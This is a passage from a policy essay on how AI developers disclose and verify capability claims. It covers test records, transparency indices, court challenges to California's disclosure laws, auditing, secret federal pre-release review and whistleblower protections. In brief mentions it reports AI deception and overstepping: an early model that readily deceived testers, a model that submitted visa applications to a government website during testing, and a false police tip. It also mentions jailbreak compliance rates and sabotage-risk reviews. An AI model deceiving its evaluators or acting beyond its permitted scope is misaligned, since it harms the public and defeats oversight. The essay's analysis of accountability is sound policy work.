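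| Tasks | 400 bugs in business software, all reported after the model's training ended | 40 widely used programs, fully updated |
| Settings | One attempt, 2 million tokens, the tools customers get | Ten attempts per program, 50 million tokens each, hacking tools, safeguards off |
| Result | 312 of 400 (78%) | Working attacks on 3 of 40 programs (7.5%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 74% to 82% | 3% to 20% |
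| Result with other settings | 356 of 400 (89%) with ten attempts | 0 of 40 with one attempt and customers' settings |
| Effort | Two engineers for one week | Five specialists for six weeks; results were still improving when they stopped |
| Registered in advance | Yes, with a second test on older software: 122 of 200 (61%) | Yes; one working attack would cross the threshold |
| Action taken | Advertisement links to this record | Identity checks for security work; warnings to the makers of the three programs |
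| Withheld | The test questions, to keep them out of training data | The prompts, and the programs' names until their makers fix the flaws |
| After the update to version 3.2 | 284 of 400 (71%); advertisement changed the same day | Not yet retested; safeguards stay in place |

Without such a record, the developer could truthfully have advertised 89% and told officials that the model had failed to attack any of 40 programs. With the record, a company that runs old software can see that 61% is a better guide to the results it will get. Officials can see that the model crossed the threshold and that more effort would probably have produced more attacks.

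### Whether disclosure duties work

Most developers disclose much less than this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they publish the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests. The average score was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

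The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. The researchers also made some indicators stricter and added new companies. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it had used for training, but not in 2025.

Developers tend to publish capability and risk scores, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how far leaked answers raised the scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier model developers rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks.

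Pressure has had some effect even without a law. When the index's researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, only seven of the 23 companies they contacted submitted reports, half as many as in 2024. The three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses, which fits the theory that companies disclose more when informed buyers would hold silence against them, but three companies are weak evidence.

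Signatories of the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher on the index than other companies, but they may have been more open before they signed. The index came out before SB 53 took effect, and it measures whether companies publish information, not whether the information is true.

Better evidence about registering tests comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large US-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard for such research, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. The drop is what one would expect if researchers had previously chosen which outcome to emphasise after seeing the results, though other changes, such as better existing treatments,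 could explain part of it.

Registration does little if nobody compares the plan with the published report. For *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found misreported outcomes in 58.

Companies can also comply with a disclosure law without revealing much. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve topics, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material and information from users. Requiring companies to report a test result as a count, such as "312 of 400", along with the test settings, leaves less room for vagueness.

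### Secrets, hazards and small firms

xAI has sued to overturn AB 2013, partly on the ground that it forces the company to give away trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that this claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which limits the government's power to take private property. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret. But he found that xAI hadn't shown its data or methods to be uniquely sensitive compared with its competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*.

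Companies have less reason to keep test results secret than training data. A score reveals little about how to build a model, and customers can often measure a product's accuracy themselves. Companies have a better reason to protect their test questions, since publishing them would spoil the test. They could describe the questions and release a few they no longer use.

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm. The prompts that made Alder attack three programs would be useful to a criminal, so the developer should withhold them. Without the prompts, criminals could still use the result to choose which model to try, but they can also experiment with models themselves, and developers already publish hacking scores. In biology, even describing the task could be dangerous, so a developer might publish only that its model had crossed a threshold.

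The burden on small companies depends on what triggers each duty. If companies must publish a test only when they publish a number from it, a start-up that has checked 50 hospital records might need to publish a single page, and a company that advertises no numbers would not need to publish anything. A start-up that builds on a larger developer's model could link to that developer's record for claims about the model itself.

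Searching thoroughly for dangerous capabilities costs far more, so lawmakers should require it only for the most capable models. AB 2013 applies to companies of any size, while most of SB 53's duties depend partly on a company's revenue. For dangerous capabilities, the model's ability is a better basis for the requirement than the company's size, because a small company's model could do just as much damage.

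### Limits on compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the US government's power to make companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts may apply:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and few laws survive.
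- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, applies to factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech. They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most survive.

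In March 2026 Judge Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He thought the training data summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For example, someone with medical questions might want to know whether a model was trained on medical information. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising. He also said xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had produced more evidence.

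xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. At the hearing on 18 November, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation supports California in the case, expects the state to win. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out the argument that such laws should face a relaxed standard because they help the public get accurate information about commercial products.

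The same appeals court ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on 9 November. The judges were divided, and they decided only which side was likely to win. They allowed California to require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but held that the state probably can't require companies to report emissions from suppliers and customers, or to publish reports on the financial risks of climate change.

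Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports required companies to predict uncertain events, such as future laws and lawsuits, and to make value judgements on a politically contested subject. A company's own emissions, by contrast, are a matter of fact. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's comparison of emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets".

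On this reasoning, a duty to report that Alder fixed 312 of 400 bugs should be fairly safe, because it concerns a measured fact about the company's own product. A duty to estimate the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe looks more like a climate risk report. SB 53 may be vulnerable because it requires developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. California could reply that the risk comes from the developer's own product and that the law lets developers choose their own thresholds. But Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Ninth Circuit has also blocked a law requiring online services to report on the risks their products pose to children, because it made them give opinions on what was harmful.

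The climate ruling also shows that states need evidence for their disclosure laws. The court accepted California's interest in cutting emissions after seeing studies in which emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting. It rejected the state's argument that the law would prevent misleading claims, because California hadn't shown that companies routinely misled people when they discussed climate change. A state defending an AI disclosure law could point to the FTC's cases, but most of those ended in settlements with small companies that admitted nothing.

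Disclosure duties that apply only when a company advertises a number are probably the easiest to defend. They resemble the corrections to advertising that *Zauderer* first allowed, and a company can avoid them by dropping the number. A duty to reveal a dangerous capability would also bind a company that had said nothing about it. Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges may be warier of laws that make a company suggest its own product is harmful, as this duty would. Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by requiring the result of a defined test, such as "working attacks on 3 of 40 programs", and letting the developer explain in its own words how dangerous that is.

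## Who checks the claims, and what only regulators see

A record like Alder's is of little use if the developer could have made it up. A customer can read that five specialists spent six weeks trying to make the model attack 40 programs, but can't tell whether they did. An invented record may do more harm than a vague boast, because people tend to trust detail.

Sales claims can take little work to check. Suppose Alder fixes 61% of the 400 bugs in its developer's test, not the advertised 78%. If an outsider reran the test on 50 of those bugs, chosen at random, Alder would reach the advertised rate only about 1% of the time. A claim that a model can't do something takes far more work to check, because the outsider has to repeat the whole search for that ability with equally good specialists and tools.

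### Who does the checking

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders review the developer's own tests | Documents, and perhaps answers from staff | Limited, because the developer chose and ran the tests | Donors or the developer | Often the developer, by contract |
| A third-party evaluator tests the model | The model itself, often for only a few weeks | Depends on the developer for access to the next model | Donors or the developer | The evaluator, though the developer may have to approve |
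| A government institute tests the model | The model, sometimes without its safeguards | No commercial ties, but exposed to politics | Taxpayers | The government |
| A licensed auditor examines the company | Any records the law lets the auditor demand | Can lose its licence, but wants to keep its client | Usually the audited company | The law, which normally requires a short public opinion |

The last row describes financial auditing, since AI has no comparable profession yet.

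A review can find weak reasoning even if the reviewer runs no tests. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage work it was given. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. But a reviewer who relies on the developer's results may not notice if the testers stopped too early.

Direct testing can contradict a developer's claims. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, tested the version released in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI probably hadn't invented its figure, since the released model differed from the announced one, and Epoch used a newer set of problems and possibly less computing power. But a customer who expected the released model to score 25%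 would have been disappointed.

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. The contract barred Epoch from disclosing this until around when OpenAI announced o3. Epoch still published a result that was awkward for OpenAI, but readers could only give it credit for that once they knew about the funding.

METR doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Evaluators often have to choose between getting more information and being free to publish what they find. If ten evaluators test a model, three find serious faults and the developer can block publication, the public may see only the other seven reports. Contracts should at least let evaluators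 disclose that a test took place and whether they agree with the developer's conclusion. The FTC's interest in METR may also make evaluators more guarded.

Some developers publish outside criticism of their models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version because it readily deceived testers. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem before release.

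A government institute doesn't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 the US testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the study. A government may be more willing to publish bad news about a foreign company than about a domestic competitor.

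That centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has since stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In August Congress began asking why. The centre has no permanent leader, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, AISI. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

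Critics fear that officials will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others expect the centre's closeness to the president to bring it influence and money. Either could be right, but outsiders will have trouble telling which as long as the centre publishes nothing.

### When the audited company pays

Financial auditors have long had to judge the companies that pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after accounting fraud. Congress then banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a public board to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors.

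Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, offer a clearer comparison because two of them switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers at different times. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P also began charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose, and the difference disappeared.

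In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. In a field experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

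Regulators could copy most of this for AI by charging developers a fee, assigning the evaluator and repeating a sample of the tests. Random assignment would work less well at first because few organisations can test the most advanced models, and their staff may hope to work for the developers one day.

The White House has chosen a looser arrangement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a two-page accord with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company NVIDIA. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of checks on each company:

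- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the others' reports.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The external auditor's report goes to the board committee, not the public, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether companies keep their commitments. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the administration may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. The NAD shows that such a body can be useful, but most NAD cases start when a competitor complains. AI developers might complain about each other less if they all wanted to avoid stricter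 rules.

### The government's early access to models

In two-tier disclosure, regulators see details that the public doesn't. American bank examiners, for example, give each bank a confidential rating, while the Federal Reserve publishes the results of its stress tests on large banks. An AI developer could give officials the prompts that made its model attack a program and tell the public only how many attacks worked. People then have to trust the officials, which is easier if they know the rules the officials follow.

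The US government's framework for early access to AI models keeps the rules secret too. It comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the definition.

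Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. That limited release may come well before the public launch. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. An article in Just Security argues that the president couldn't have required licences anyway without statutory authority. Another article there calls the lack of mandatory licensing the order's main flaw, because a voluntary system can't bind a developer that refuses to take part.

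In practice, refusing may be risky. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Conner returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

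Conner's think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But export controls have legal force even if the framework doesn't, and after June, developers probably won't treat the next request as purely voluntary.

### What secrecy costs

The framework was ready by early August, but the administration decided to show it only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In September the two sides agreed on which documents the government would look for. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on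 Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). The records included a seven-page framework dated 31 July.

The government has the same good reasons to hide the benchmark as developers have to hide their test questions and hacking prompts, but those reasons don't obviously apply to the procedure. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The government still withheld the framework, partly under the exemption for classified national security information.

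One drawback is that outsiders can't interpret a claim about the review. If a developer advertises that "the US government examined our model before release", a hospital might take this as a sign of safety. But the hospital can't find out whether the model passed, what passing means, or whether officials tested anything except its ability to hack. Even the FTC might need classified results to show that the advertisement was misleading.

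Secrecy also hurts developers outside the process, which have to guess whether their next model will be covered. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller labs have complained about this. Tech Policy Press adds that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when time runs out. It suggests that a developer should be free to release its model if the government misses the deadline.

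Favouritism is also harder to detect. Conner's example is an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a powerful model and denies it to the other. Nothing suggests this has happened, but if it did, the public would have no list of trusted partners to check.

More than two dozen groups from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. The White House could publish the deadlines, the list of partners and a one-line result for each model without revealing any test questions.

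### The demand for immediate notice

The government's October demand for notice of incidents is broader than the access framework, but its legal basis is less clear. The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing. The department processed none of them. Another incident involved a false tip to the Philadelphia police about a murder.

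On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force responded that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. They called this "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reprints the statement, which cites the government's agreement with the leading developers and a "critical national security obligation", but cites no statute and sets no penalty.

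The statement also doesn't define "incident", so a literal reading could include a chatbot giving one customer a wrong answer. The California and New York laws do define the incidents that developers must report, and they set fixed deadlines. A company that ignored the federal demand would probably face pressure through contracts or export controls before it faced court action.

An immediate deadline also can't help with incidents that the company hasn't noticed. Anthropic's model submitted the first visa application in May, and the company discovered the incidents in late September.

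### Insiders

Employees often know both what a test found and what the company said about it, so they can correct a false claim that no outsider would think to question. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents for reporting violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

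A salesperson who knows that an accuracy figure is invented would have to rely on a more general whistleblower law. If the figure has misled investors, the SEC can pay an informant 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a case with penalties above $1 million. The FTC has no similar reward scheme.

A dispute at OpenAI shows where the protection may end. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.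 Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Developers need to stop staff from passing on dangerous details or trade secrets. But outside evaluators get much of their information from the developer's employees, who may now say less. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect a disclosure made only to METR, because the law's list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators. Developers and evaluators could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in writing which employees may talk to the evaluator and what they may discuss.

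### Making a false claim unprofitable

Checking also affects whether a company can expect to profit from a false claim. A company that cares only about money will be deterred when *pF* > *G*, where *p* is the chance that someone detects the falsehood, *F* is the total penalty and *G* is the gain.

Suppose a developer discovers just before a launch that its model can attack hospital networks. Adding safeguards would take a month, and the product will earn $100 million a month. The developer could launch at once and say that its tests found nothing. If the only penalty is a fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, the developer makes more money by lying, even if the state is certain to find out, because the product would earn back the fine in about seven hours.

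With a one in five chance of detection, the total penalty would have to exceed $500 million. If outside testing raised that chance to one in two, $200 million would be enough. The gain may be smaller than a month's revenue, because running the model costs money and some customers would buy a month later. But even a gain of $10 million is ten times the fine. Lawsuits and lost customers add to the total penalty, so the deterrent is stronger than the fine alone.

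Excluding a company from government contracts could cost it much more than a fine. American agencies can generally bar a dishonest contractor for up to three years. The threat is weaker against a developer whose model the government can't easily replace. Officials could also use exclusion to punish a company for unrelated reasons. The Center for American Progress points to the Defense Department's long fight to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which followed a contract dispute.

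Personal liability reaches the people who decide what a company says, and they can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. A similar certificate for dangerous-capability results would give executives a reason to ask how hard the testers had tried. It might also give executives a reason to avoid learning about bad results, so the law would need to make them responsible for a proper search.

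A compulsory correction informs the people who believed a claim that it was false, which exclusion and prison do not. In 1975 the FTC ordered the maker of Listerine, a mouthwash advertised for decades as a remedy for colds, to include the sentence "Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity" in its next $10 million of advertising. An appeals court upheld the sentence two years later, but struck out the opening words "contrary to prior advertising" because the correction was clear without them. A correction does little to a company beyond embarrassing it and losing it some sales, so by itself it would rarely deter a $100 million lie. The developer would have to publish the correction wherever it made the claim, including in its reports to officials, and soon enough for a hospital to disconnect the model.
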